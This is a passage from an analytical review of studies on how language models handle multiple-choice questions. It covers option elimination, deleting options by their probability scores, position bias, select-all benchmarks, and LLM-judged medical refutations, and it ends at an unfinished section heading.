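In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the comparison with newer models than those from 2023: Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024, and Gemma-3-12B, from 2025. They ended the prompt with "Incorrect Option:" and read off the probability of each letter, so no reply could be misread and the models wrote no reasons. A program then repeatedly deleted the letter that the model rated most likely to be incorrect. The last remaining option was correct far less often than the option the model chose directly. On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 28.8% for Qwen and from 43.0% to 12.3% for Gemma, the latter barely above guessing.

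Elimination and picking the right option performed more similarly when newer models could reason first. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two small models from 2024 reason step by step and then identify either the correct options or the wrong ones. They tested the models on 4,607 four-option questions from 17 MMLU subjects and 1,015 from a Chinese medical exam.

| Model and test | Pick correct options | Pick wrong options |
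|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU subjects | 65.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical exam | 77.1% | 74.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU subjects | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, medical exam | 75.9% | 73.5% |

Only GLM's 2.3-point advantage for elimination on MMLU is significant by the z-test from the previous section (z ≈ 2.3). The difference was much larger in high-school mathematics, where elimination scored 86.9% against 75.0% for Qwen and 81.4% against 62.2% for GLM. These gaps are too large to be chance on 270 questions, and they are the opposite of what the 2+2\*2 example would suggest. Perhaps the models checked their calculations against every option when they had to list the wrong ones, but Gao and colleagues don't investigate this.

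The researchers' scoring rule may have contributed. It counts a reply as correct if the model accepts the right option, even if the model also accepts wrong ones. A model that rules out two of four options and accepts the other two could therefore get full credit. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and it could favour either prompt, since both ask for "options" in the plural.

Combining the two prompts gave higher scores than using either one alone, but the extra votes may account for the whole gain. On the medical exam, Qwen scored 80.2% and GLM 78.9% with a vote over four replies, two to each prompt. The single-prompt scores came from only two replies, with ties counted as wrong, and nobody tested a vote over four replies to the direct prompt.

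Elimination did worse with images. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed models that accept both images and text a photo, such as one of a bird, with four possible descriptions. Choosing by rejecting three descriptions lowered accuracy for every model they tried it on. In a related test, none of the descriptions fitted, and the models correctly chose "None of the above" only 3% to 33.5% of the time. Models that usually fail to reject every option may also have trouble rejecting all but one.

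None of these experiments tested elimination on a text-only reasoning model from 2026. The narrower gap in *StateSwap* fits the earlier trend of better models being better at elimination, but it comes from only two models, scored with a lenient rule.

### Deleting options by their scores

The deletion methods avoid the confusion of asking a model for a wrong answer. The model only has to pick the right option, and a program uses the model's probabilities to shorten the list. Ma and Du had a program replace every option scoring below the average with a placeholder, then asked the model again. This raised the average accuracy of their main model, FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion parameters), from 61.4% to 65.2% across eight reasoning tests.

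The method did best on logic. Ma and Du checked this pattern on eight further tasks, where the method raised scores by 7 to 19 points on the four that needed logical reasoning but lowered them by 2 to 6 points on the four that needed everyday or social knowledge. The pattern was less clear with ChatGPT. On a task about combining concepts, which Ma and Du also count as logical, masking had raised the small model's score by 12 points but lowered ChatGPT's by nearly 13. ChatGPT's largest gain, from 4.8% to 50.4% on questions about coloured objects, probably had little to do with elimination. The much smaller FLAN-T5 scored 53.8% on that task without masking, which suggests that the program misread ChatGPT's original replies.

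Zhu and colleagues instead delete the eliminated options and reletter the rest. They score each option by the probability of its letter, but a model may favour some letters regardless of the question. Suppose a model gives A an average probability of 0.40 over many questions and C an average of 0.20. If it now gives A 0.36 and C 0.24, A is more likely than C, but it is below its usual level while C is above its own. Zhu and colleagues divide each probability by the letter's average, so C scores higher, at 1.2 to A's 0.9.

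Without this correction, deletion lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on arithmetic questions from 74.2% to 65.1%. When the researchers always put the right answer under A, the uncorrected method appeared to work well, raising accuracy from 92.9% to 98.9%. Other biases can probably mislead a deletion step too. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified birds correctly 71.2% of the time when all four descriptions were long, but only 45.2% when the correct one was short. A program that deletes whichever option GPT-4o rates least likely would therefore tend to delete short correct options.

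With the correction, deletion raised mean accuracy on all four tests. The table gives the mean accuracy of six open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions per test.

| Test (options) | No deletion | Delete all below average | Delete one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues about time (3) | 84.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Arithmetic (7) | 69.6% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| Proverbs that fit a story (10) | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.0% |
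| MMLU-Pro (10) | 46.3% | 48.9% | 48.2% |

The largest gain came on arithmetic, where some distractors are very strange. In the sample question, "What is 7741 times 3149?", two of the four options shown are "house" and "Banana". The gain was at most 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, whose distractors are more like those in a real exam. These models also answered without reasoning, and the best scored 59.4% on MMLU-Pro, far below current reasoning models.

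Deleting options worked better than masking them. Ma and Du had found little difference, but when Zhu and colleagues used the same corrected scores for both, deletion scored 5 to 7 points higher in all four comparisons. Masking did worse than leaving the list unchanged in three of the four. The models still gave some probability to the letters of the masked options, which could distort the choice among the others.

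*Exclusion of Thought* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that deletes options only when the model is unsure. If the gap between the probabilities of the two leading options is above a threshold, the more likely one becomes the answer. Otherwise the program deletes the least likely option and asks the model again. In one example, from the algebra test AQuA, two balls circle a track, one taking 13 minutes per lap and the other 7. They next meet at the start after 91 minutes, which is option A.

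| Round | A (correct) | B | C | D | E | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 0.245 | 0.278 | 0.168 | 0.191 | 0.116 | 0.033 |
| One option deleted | 0.378 | 0.334 | 0.178 | 0.108 | – | 0.044 |
| Two deleted | 0.486 | 0.429 | 0.084 | – | – | 0.057 |
| Three deleted | 0.798 | 0.201 | – | – | – | 0.597 |

The threshold rises as the list gets shorter, because a gap between two options is easier to reach than the same gap among five. The formula is

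θ_new = θ + (0.85 − θ)(1 − options left / original options)²

With a starting threshold of 0.2 and five options, the threshold would be 0.226 when four are left and 0.434 when two are left. In this example, the model would therefore keep going until the third deletion. The full method also multiplies all the remaining scores by the model's confidence in the deletions so far. This number is the same for every option, so it can't change which one scores highest, but it narrows the gap between scores and may delay the answer.

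Despite the method's name, the model doesn't write out its thoughts in the main version. It is prompted to output only an option, and the program reads the letter probabilities. For GPT-3.5, whose probabilities they couldn't access, Fu and colleagues tried a version in which the model wrote out its eliminations. They describe this version as "not an optimal solution" because the model could still see the rejected options.

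The main version raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of six models (from 2023 and 2024) and five tests, by between 0.16 and 4.20 points. So many small gains in the same direction are unlikely if the method has no effect. The text also lists a gain of 6.84 points on AQuA, but the AQuA gains in the two main tables range from 1.30 to 4.10 points. Those gains are less certain than they look, since the scores are consistent with a test of 254 questions, the size of AQuA's usual test set. At that size, Llama-3-8B's rise from 29.92% to 33.07% would be eight more correct answers (z ≈ 0.8).

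For Llama-3-8B, the extra rounds raised the average time per question from 0.95 to 1.54 seconds on AQuA and from 1.51 to 2.77 seconds on GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of a school mathematics test. Fu and colleagues didn't check whether taking a vote among several answers would have been a better use of that time.

### Is a long list a "cognitive load"?

Fu and colleagues attribute their gains to reduced "cognitive load", arguing that wrong options draw the model's attention away from the right one. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they used the answer key to remove wrong options themselves. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K-MC rose from 35.61% with four options to 57.15% with two.

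But shorter lists also make guessing easier. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With n options, its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, an accuracy of 35.61% with four options means that k = (0.3561 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.141. With two options, the same model should score 0.141 + 0.859/2, or 57.1%. Fu and colleagues observed almost exactly this result, so cognitive load isn't needed to explain their most dramatic example.

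On the other tests, the guessing model predicts too small a rise in accuracy. Its assumption of blind guessing is probably too strict, since a language model that gets a question wrong may still rank the right answer above some of the wrong ones. At the other extreme, its second choice might always be right, so it would correct its answer whenever the wrong option it had picked was removed. The table compares the predictions from both assumptions with Llama-3-8B's accuracy after Fu and colleagues removed two wrong options, assuming they chose those options at random.

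| Test (original options) | All options | Predicted: blind guessing | Observed | Predicted: second choice always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (4) | 35.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 78.5% |
| AQuA (5) | 29.9% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| ARC (4) | 82.4% | 88.3% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 76.8% | 80.7% | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 37.4% | 39.2% | 40.7% | 51.3% |

Every observed score is at or above the blind-guessing prediction and below the other prediction. Partial knowledge is enough to explain this. On ARC, for example, Llama often seems to have narrowed the choice to the right answer and one distractor, so removing that distractor helped more than a lucky guess would. A model that ranks the options in a fixed order would benefit in the same way, even if long lists didn't distract it at all.

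Fu and colleagues also added clearly wrong options, and one extra option lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 5.3 points. A model with fixed preferences should ignore an absurd option, so the drop suggests some distraction. But blind guessing would also lower accuracy, because some guesses would land on the new option. On GSM8K-MC, the guessing model predicts a fall to 31.3%, and the observed score was 33.8%. On AQuA, it predicts 27.0%, and the observed score was 24.6%. The larger drop on AQuA could be due to chance in a test of that size.

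Letting the model choose which options to delete is a better test of the idea, because both simple explanations then predict no gain. A model that guesses blindly is as likely to delete the right option as any other, which cancels the benefit of a shorter list. With five options, the right one survives two random deletions 3/5 of the time, and a guess among the remaining three then finds it 1/3 of the time, so overall accuracy is 1/5, the same as guessing among all five. A model with fixed preferences would delete its least favourite options and then choose the same answer as before.

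The actual gains were mostly a few points, so guessing alone doesn't seem to explain them. In the example with the two balls, the model rated B more likely than A, but after option E was deleted it rated A more likely than B. B would have stayed ahead if the other probabilities had all grown in proportion, so the presence of an unlikely option had changed how the model compared the likely ones.

That change may come from distraction or from the second attempt itself. Deletion may give some of the remaining options new letters or positions, and small models often change their answers when that happens. Asking again with all the options in a different order would separate the two explanations, but neither Fu and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tried it. Zhu and colleagues report that the right option's probability rose after deletion, typically on more than 70% of questions. This is weak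 evidence, because when a program removes options, their probability has to go to the ones that remain.

### How elimination errors add up

Because a deleted option can't be restored, the risk of losing the right one grows with every step. If each step keeps the right option 95% of the time, four steps keep it only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. To match direct answering with accuracy *a* on *n*-option questions, elimination has to keep the right option at an average rate of *a*^(1/(*n*−1)) over its *n* − 1 steps. A model that directly answers 87% of ten-option questions correctly would need about 98.5% per step.

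*It's Not Easy Being Wrong* reports an experiment in which LLaMA-2 70B eliminated options from CommonsenseQA questions one at a time, with a chain of thought at every step. After each elimination, the researchers also had the model choose an answer directly from the remaining options.

| Options deleted | Right option still in the list | Correct if the model now chooses directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78.2% |
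| 1 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 59.8% |

The success rate of the individual eliminations fell from 94% to 92%, 88% and 79%, since the most tempting distractor tends to remain until the end. Shorter lists made the direct choice easier. When the right option was still there, the model chose it 87% of the time from two options, compared with 78% from all five. But by the time only two options were left, it had already deleted the right one on 24% of the questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, four eliminations left the right answer only 19.4% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

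A high success rate at elimination can also be misleading, because a random guess among five options hits a wrong one 80% of the time. Fu and colleagues argue that their method is sound because models correctly exclude a wrong option much more often than they pick the right answer. On AQuA, however, their plotted exclusion accuracy lies between about 74% and 82%, close to the chance level for the first deletion. They measured it only on questions where the model was unsure, which are the hard ones, but the method deletes options only on those questions.

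Deleting fewer options lowers the risk of removing the right one but doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Ma and Du's program removed only the lowest-scoring option, the right one remained on 91.9% of questions, but final accuracy was 68.7%. The model chose wrongly on about a quarter of the questions where the right option remained, so most of its errors came from the final choice.

*Prune 'n Predict* (2025), from JPMorgan Chase's AI research group, applies conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting this risk in advance, to answer options. In the standard form, the researcher first gives the model questions with known answers and records the score it gives each right option. With 500 such questions and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 25th lowest of those scores. On a new question, the program keeps every option that scores at least as high as the cutoff and deletes the rest,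 and the model then answers the shortened question. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the program will keep the right option at least 95% of the time on average.

The number of deletions therefore varies with the model's confidence. A confident model may keep only one option, which settles the answer. An unsure one may keep them all, so asking again adds nothing. A stricter target such as 99% would delete fewer right answers but also fewer distractors.

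## Does per-option reasoning make answers more consistent?

A model can be consistent in three ways. It can choose the same option when the list is reordered, give the same answer when the prompt is repeated, or reach verdicts that fit together, accepting exactly one option when only one can be right. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a model might choose "stay the same" for the melting ice question in every order and on every run, but still answer "true" when a separate prompt asks whether the water level rises.

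### Reordered lists and repeated runs

BiasPrompting's total accuracy was steady over three orderings, but individual answers can change even when total accuracy doesn't, so Hanna and Feng use two other measures. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model doesn't choose the same option in all four rotations of the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC). The position spread (RStd) is the standard deviation of the model's four success rates when the right option is listed first, second, third and fourth.

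Position spread and flip rate can give opposite results. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time wherever the correct option appears, so its position spread is zero. But it picks the same option in all four rotations on one question in 64, so its flip rate is 98%.

The table shows both measures for 1,140 MMLU questions, first for direct answers and then for ordinary chain of thought. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models answered 100 of the questions four times, with the options in the same order each time.

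| Model | Flip rate | Position spread (points) | Answer changed on repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% → 13.1% | 2.0 → 0.6 | 0% → 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% → 21.3% | 0.4 → 0.7 | 3% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% → 33.8% | 2.3 → 3.6 | 1% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% → 53.3% | 5.6 → 0.8 | 10% → 27% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of all four models, but it clearly lowered the flip rate only for GPT-4.1 mini. Answers can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When GPT-4.1 mini answered in its own words without seeing the options, and a second prompt matched that answer to one of them, its flip rate fell to 12.6% while its accuracy stayed at about 82%.

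Repeated runs with the options in the same order help show how much of each flip rate comes from reordering. All the models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, but commercial services don't guarantee identical replies. This affects chains of thought more than one-letter answers, because one different word early in the reasoning can change everything after it. When Qwen answered directly, only 1% of its answers changed between runs, so nearly all of its 31% flip rate must come from the order of the options. When it reasoned, 21% changed without any reordering.

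Subtracting the last column from the flip rate gives a rough estimate of the effect of order alone. By this estimate, reasoning cut the order effect from about 30 points to 13 for Qwen, from 45 to 26 for Llama, and from around 20 to 9 for both GPT and Claude. It also made all four models less consistent across repeated runs, which nearly cancelled out the improvement in three of the flip rates. The estimate rests on only 100 repeated questions, and it ignores questions whose answers would have changed for either reason. Neither measurement covered a prompt that asks for reasons about every option. Such a prompt produces more text, so it probably leaves more room for variation between runs.

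Larger models have less position bias to begin with. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer under A for every MMLU question, then under B, C and D, and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" shrank the gap for six of eight models. It fell from 15.3 to 5.1 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but it mostly closed when DeepSeek-V3.2 used its reasoning mode.

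A per-option prompt therefore has little position bias left to remove when a reasoning model answers four-option questions in English. More bias remains in other languages, and GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points on the Chinese version of the test even with chain of thought. Li and colleagues measure only these overall gaps, so a model with a gap near zero could still change many individual answers.

### When several options are right

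*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing a per-option prompt. It has 1,604 "select all that apply" questions, each with about 3 to 15 options, at least two of which are correct. In one question, a news item reports that Bangladesh passed on a tender for soft wheat, and the model must pick which of six topics the item covers. The correct answers are "wheat" and "grain".

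An exact match requires selecting all the correct options and no others. Precision is the share of the selected options that are correct. A model that selects only "wheat" has a precision of 100% on that question but no exact match. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, got an exact match on 41.8% of questions.

The default prompt already asked for step-by-step thinking, so it is a baseline for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The option-by-option prompt told the model to work out what the question asks, evaluate each option individually and then list the correct ones. Xu and colleagues report averages over three models, which they don't name. In the last column, a negative number means the models selected too few options.

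| Prompt | Exact match | Precision | Position spread | Options selected minus options correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 33.0% | 84.6% | 7.37 | −0.25 |
| Option by option | 30.5% | 86.3% | 4.81 | −0.64 |
| Ordinary, with five solved examples | 28.4% | 76.6% | 17.33 | −0.42 |
| Option by option, with five solved examples | 30.9% | 85.8% | 7.93 | −0.48 |
| Ordinary, told how many options are correct | 54.0% | 83.3% | 3.45 | −0.08 |

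Going through the options one by one made the models' success more even across positions and their selections slightly more precise. But they also missed more correct options, and exact matches fell by 2.5 points. The models seem to have become too quick to reject options, possibly because they apply a stricter standard when they examine each one alone and look for a fault. For example, a model checking "grain" by itself might reject it because the word doesn't appear in the text about wheat.

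A simpler explanation is that the prompts are worded differently. The default prompt says to "choose all correct answers", while the option-by-option prompt, as printed, opens with the instruction to "choose the best answer" and only later refers to correct answers in the plural. That opening may account for some of the missing selections. Using the same opening in both prompts would have been easy and would have made the comparison much cleaner.

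Both prompts with solved examples open with the "best answer" line, although the ordinary one later adds an instruction to select every option that applies. The option-by-option prompt did better than the ordinary one on exact matches, precision and position spread. But its examples included reasoning about each option, while the ordinary prompt's examples gave only the answers, and those answer-only examples made results much worse. Compared with the plain default prompt, the option-by-option prompt with examples had no advantage in position spread (7.93 against 7.37).

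The position spread also has a weakness. Xu and colleagues showed each question's options in one fixed order, so the spread compares different questions at different positions. For example, only questions with at least 15 options have an option O, which includes the law and biomedicine questions but not the news questions, which have six options. Hanna and Feng had a similar problem when they had models score each option in a separate prompt. The prompts didn't show the options' positions, but the position spread on MMLU was still between 2.3 and 3.6. One cause was that the correct answer to 41 questions was something like "all of the above", which is hard to judge without the other options, and 37 of those answers were listed last.

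The SATA-Bench comparison used the same questions for every prompt, so the mix of questions alone can't explain the drop from 7.37 to 4.81. But a prompt could lower the figure by changing how models handle the long legal questions, without making the models less sensitive to position. Measuring the flip rate would show whether that sensitivity fell. Xu and colleagues shuffled the options in a separate test, but only with the default prompt.

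Exact matches rose by 21 points when the models were given the number of correct options, the largest gain in the table (last row). Without that number, the models could often identify the strongest options but still select too many or too few. An ordinary multiple-choice question always has one correct option, so the models already have the number.

### Verdicts that fit together

Asking about each option in a separate prompt removes the order of the options, but the verdicts may conflict. Xu and colleagues tried this with seven small models and took the first word of each reply as "yes" or "no", which left no room for reasoning. Some models accepted nearly every option. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B accepted about 90% of the correct options, but only 40% of the options it accepted were correct, and it got the whole set right on 0.1% of questions. Phi-4-mini-reasoning accepted options almost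 as readily and got 4.4% of the sets right. Both models are trained to reason before answering, which may be why they did so badly without reasoning. Phi-3 7B and Qwen2.5-14B each got about 25% of the sets right, compared with 3% and 6% when a program read all the answers from a single prompt.

This leniency is the opposite of what happened with the option-by-option prompt, where the models wrote out their reasoning and rejected too much. The two results come from different models as well as different prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

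A simple formula shows how quickly errors in separate verdicts add up. Let s be the chance that the model accepts the right option, and t the chance that it rejects a given distractor. With n options, one of them right, the chance that every verdict is correct is

s × tⁿ⁻¹

If s and t are both 0.9, a model is right about nine options in ten, but it would judge every option correctly on only 66% (0.9⁴) of four-option questions and 35% (0.9¹⁰) of ten-option questions.

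Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, provide real values of s and t. For each model, they collected MMLU knowledge questions that it answered correctly in every possible option order, so its accuracy and order consistency were perfect on its own set. They then turned every option into a true-or-false question, without asking for reasoning. The last column shows the formula's values for their results.

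| Model | Right option accepted (s) | Distractors rejected (t) | All four verdicts correct, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 37% |

Even GPT-4o accepted more than a quarter of the distractors on questions it had answered correctly in every order, and Llama 3 70B accepted most of them. The models also had trouble rejecting distractors when they saw the whole list. When Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose it on 60.3% of the MMLU questions and Llama 3 70B on 22.6%. On the other questions, the models mostly chose a distractor they had not chosen before. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and a short search found no repeat of the test with written reasons on a current reasoning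 model. The disagreement between choosing and eliminating in the previous section is another sign that models' judgements are inconsistent.

The formula assumes that errors on different options are independent, which is unlikely. Some questions are hard throughout, and a model that misunderstands the question will misjudge several options at once. Suppose every verdict is correct on half the questions, and each verdict is correct 80% of the time on the other half. The average is still 90%, but the chance of a fully correct set is 70% for four options, from (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, and 55% for ten instead of 35%. When errors cluster like this, the formula underestimates the chance that the whole set is correct.

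A version of the formula also helps to explain the SATA-Bench result. If k of the n options are correct, the chance of a perfect set is sᵏ × tⁿ⁻ᵏ. Suppose a prompt makes a model stricter, so that it accepts correct options less often (s drops from 0.9 to 0.8) but rejects wrong ones more often (t rises from 0.9 to 0.95). With ten options and one right answer, this raises the chance of a perfect set from 35% to 50%, because there are nine wrong options to reject. If five of the ten are right, the same change lowers it from 35% to 25%. So extra strictness could help on ordinary multiple-choice questions and hurt on SATA-Bench, where about three or four options are usually correct.

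### Why comparing the options can do better

Choosing one option from a list is easier than judging every option correctly, because the right option only has to look better than the others. Suppose a model, asked about each option in a separate prompt, considers "stay the same" (the correct answer) 80% likely to be true and "rise" 60% likely. It would accept both if it accepted everything above 50%, but it would choose correctly if it compared them. Leniency or strictness that affects all the options equally cancels out in a comparison.

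When the open models that Wang and colleagues tested wrongly accepted the most tempting distractor, their average confidence in it was 84% to 99% of their confidence in the right option. On average they were still more confident in the right option, but the gap was so small that a yes-or-no verdict often hid it.

Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that comparing options helps. In their Choice Funnel method, a program selects the option the model rates most likely, removes it from the list and asks again. It stops when the model rates "None of the above" most likely or when the model's confidence passes a set threshold. For all seven small models, the method found the complete set of correct answers more often than separate yes-or-no prompts did, with about a third as many runs of the model. It also corrects for each model's bias toward certain option letters, which could account for part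 of the gain. Without that correction, it still did better on the three models they checked, by 0.6 to 4.4 points.

Hanna and Feng had models score each option separately, after writing a brief neutral analysis of it. This makes the verdicts consistent, because the option with the highest score becomes the answer. Ordinary chain of thought was still more accurate for all four models on MMLU, and for three of them on the science questions of ARC. For Claude Haiku 4.5, separate scoring was 0.8 points more accurate on ARC.

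Part of the loss comes from options that make no sense on their own. In the MMLU sample, 78 questions had an option such as "all of the above", and scoring each option separately did 12 to 23 points worse on them than answering directly. Small models also had trouble telling the options apart. Llama's median gap between its scores for the right option and the strongest distractor was zero.

A prompt that shows the model the whole list and has it reason about each option should avoid both problems. The model can judge "all of the above" after the other options, and if it accepts two options, it can go back and look for the difference between them.

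### Lists of up to 160 options

Order matters more as the list grows. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 options, of which one was right. In one task, based on the question set HotpotQA, the model has to pick out the relevant passage of text. Another asks for a diagnosis based on hospital records from the MIMIC database. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 95.3% with 5 options to 62.2% with 160, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 99.3% to 91.2%. On the diagnosis task, the much stronger GPT-5.4 fell from 98.5% to 77.5%, and to 49.0% with 640 options.

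Longer prompts only partly explain the decline. Adding about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text barely changed Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA but lowered it by 8.5 points on the diagnosis task. The models also increasingly chose options near the top of the list. With 160 possible diagnoses, 81% of Llama's choices fell in the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. This bias remained when the options were numbered backwards, so it came from their position rather than their numbers. The later the right option appeared, the less often the model chose it over a distractor it already preferred.

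Ordinary chain of thought raised accuracy on these lists without much reducing the preference for early options. Accuracy still fell steeply as the list grew, both for models that reasoned and for models that criticised their own first choice. Lin and colleagues had more success with two ways of rearranging the task. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. The other has the model pick from the whole list in several random orders, then choose among its picks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with 160 options.

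| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list once | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 seconds |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 seconds |
| Several random orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 seconds |

Both methods also weakened the preference for early options. But the figure for random orders is doubtful. When Lin and colleagues repeated that method with five different sets of random orders, on what appears to be the same task and model, accuracy with 160 options averaged 54.4%, slightly below the accuracy from showing the list once. They cite the small variation between the five runs (about one point) as evidence that the gain is reliable and don't mention that the two figures conflict. The result for small groups has no such conflict, although grouping shares elimination's main risk of losing the right option early.

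None of these methods makes the model write a reason about every option. With 160 options, the reasons alone would take 4,000 tokens at 25 tokens each. Separate verdicts would also need to be extremely reliable. By the formula above, a model that judged each option correctly 99% of the time would get all 160 verdicts right on only 20% of questions. Small groups would make per-option reasoning more practical, because the model would only have to compare a few reasons at a time, but Lin and colleagues didn't try the combination.

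## Are the reasons for rejecting plausible distractors correct?

Answer keys don't explain why the wrong options are wrong, so a grader needs an explanation from someone who knows the subject. Spain's national medical residency exam, the MIR, is useful here because physicians publish commentaries on its questions, and some commentaries discuss each wrong option.

### Reasons compared with a physician's

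*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used these commentaries to grade four open models from 2025: Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B (the same model with extra medical training), and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both with reasoning mode off. The prompt, in Spanish, asked the models to say whether each option was "the one to mark" and give a one-sentence clinical reason, then to give a final answer. About a fifth of MIR questions ask for the false statement, so the prompt did not ask whether each option was true.

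A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the reason given for each option. It received the question, the answer key, the physician's text, and the model's verdict and reason. It labelled a reason "same" if the reason made the physician's main point, "valid" if the reason made a different point that was clinically correct and sufficient, and "wrong" if the reason was false, irrelevant, unsupported, too vague or in favour of the wrong verdict.

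Across 108 questions, the judge labelled 64 to 74% of the reasons for rejecting distractors valid, 14 to 18% the same as the physician's, and 11 to 21% wrong, depending on the model.

| Model | Correct, answering directly | Correct, with a reason per option | Correct answers with a wrong refutation | All questions: correct answer, no wrong refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 56% | 38% | 34% |
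| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 73% | 19% | 59% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 67% | 15% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77% | 62% | 13% | 54% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Qwen3-14B did best on that measure, although Gemma had the lowest rate of wrong refutations among its correct answers.

One of the wrong refutations concerns an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. Lung cancer is the most plausible cause. MedGemma rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that it doesn't usually cause clubbing, but fibrosis is a classic cause, which is why it was a tempting distractor. The physician acknowledged that the other conditions can cause clubbing but rejected them because they don't cause it so suddenly. A student reading MedGemma's explanation would learn the right answer along with a false belief about fibrosis.

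Medical training made no measurable difference. The rates were 15% for MedGemma and 13% for Gemma (p = 0.81), though with about 70 correct answers from each model, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison is also slightly uneven because each rate covers only the questions that model got right. Gemma got fewer right when it had to give reasons, so the questions counted for it may have been easier.

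Asking for reasons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 15 points and the other models' by 4 to 5. Only Gemma's loss is significant by the z-test used earlier (z ≈ 2.4). One possible cause is that the model has to write its verdict on option 1 before it has written anything about option 4. But the baseline was a direct answer, read from the probabilities of the option numbers, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary chain of thought would have caused the same drop.

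When the models answered correctly, their confidence was about the same whether or not they gave a wrong reason for rejecting a distractor, so it did not help identify wrong reasons.

### Why small error rates add up

Errors in refutations add up across a question just as errors in separate verdicts do. If each refutation is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong refutation among d distractors is

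1 − (1 − e)ᵈ

With three distractors and e = 0.15, this is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. With nine distractors, as on a ten-option question, it is 77%.

By this formula, the judge's error rates of 11 to 21% per reason would mean that 30 to 51% of questions contain at least one wrong refutation. The reported range is lower, at 13 to 38%, probably for three reasons. The judge graded only options that the physician had discussed, so some questions had fewer than three graded refutations. Wrong reasons probably cluster on hard questions, as wrong verdicts do. And the rates per reason seem to include questions that the model answered wrongly, where its argument for the distractor it chose automatically counts as a wrong reason.

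### Can the judge be trusted?

No physician has checked the judge's labels, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues print a case where the judge was wrong. The question asks which statement is true of a patient with diabetic kidney disease. One false option states that a high level of protein in the urine is unlikely. Gemma rejected it because a high level is likely, which is also the physician's reason. The judge labelled Gemma's reason wrong, and did the same for two of the other three models. It seems to have mishandled the negation, much as older models did when they had to eliminate options in questions containing "not".

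The formula also applies to the judge, so even rare mistakes of this kind matter. If every refutation were sound and the judge wrongly rejected one in twenty, it would flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of questions with three refutations each. That is about the rate reported for the two Gemma models. The fibrosis error is real, but we can't tell from the data how many of the others are. Judge mistakes at this rate would not be enough to explain Qwen3-8B's 38%.

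The judge could also be too generous. The physician's text directly supports only the reasons labelled "same", fewer than one in five. For the much larger group labelled "valid", the judge had to rely on its own medical knowledge to decide that a different reason was correct and sufficient. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4V gave flawed explanations for over a third of the medical image questions it answered correctly. That suggests the problem isn't limited to small open models, but it is weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026.

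### Can a model recognise the right refutation?

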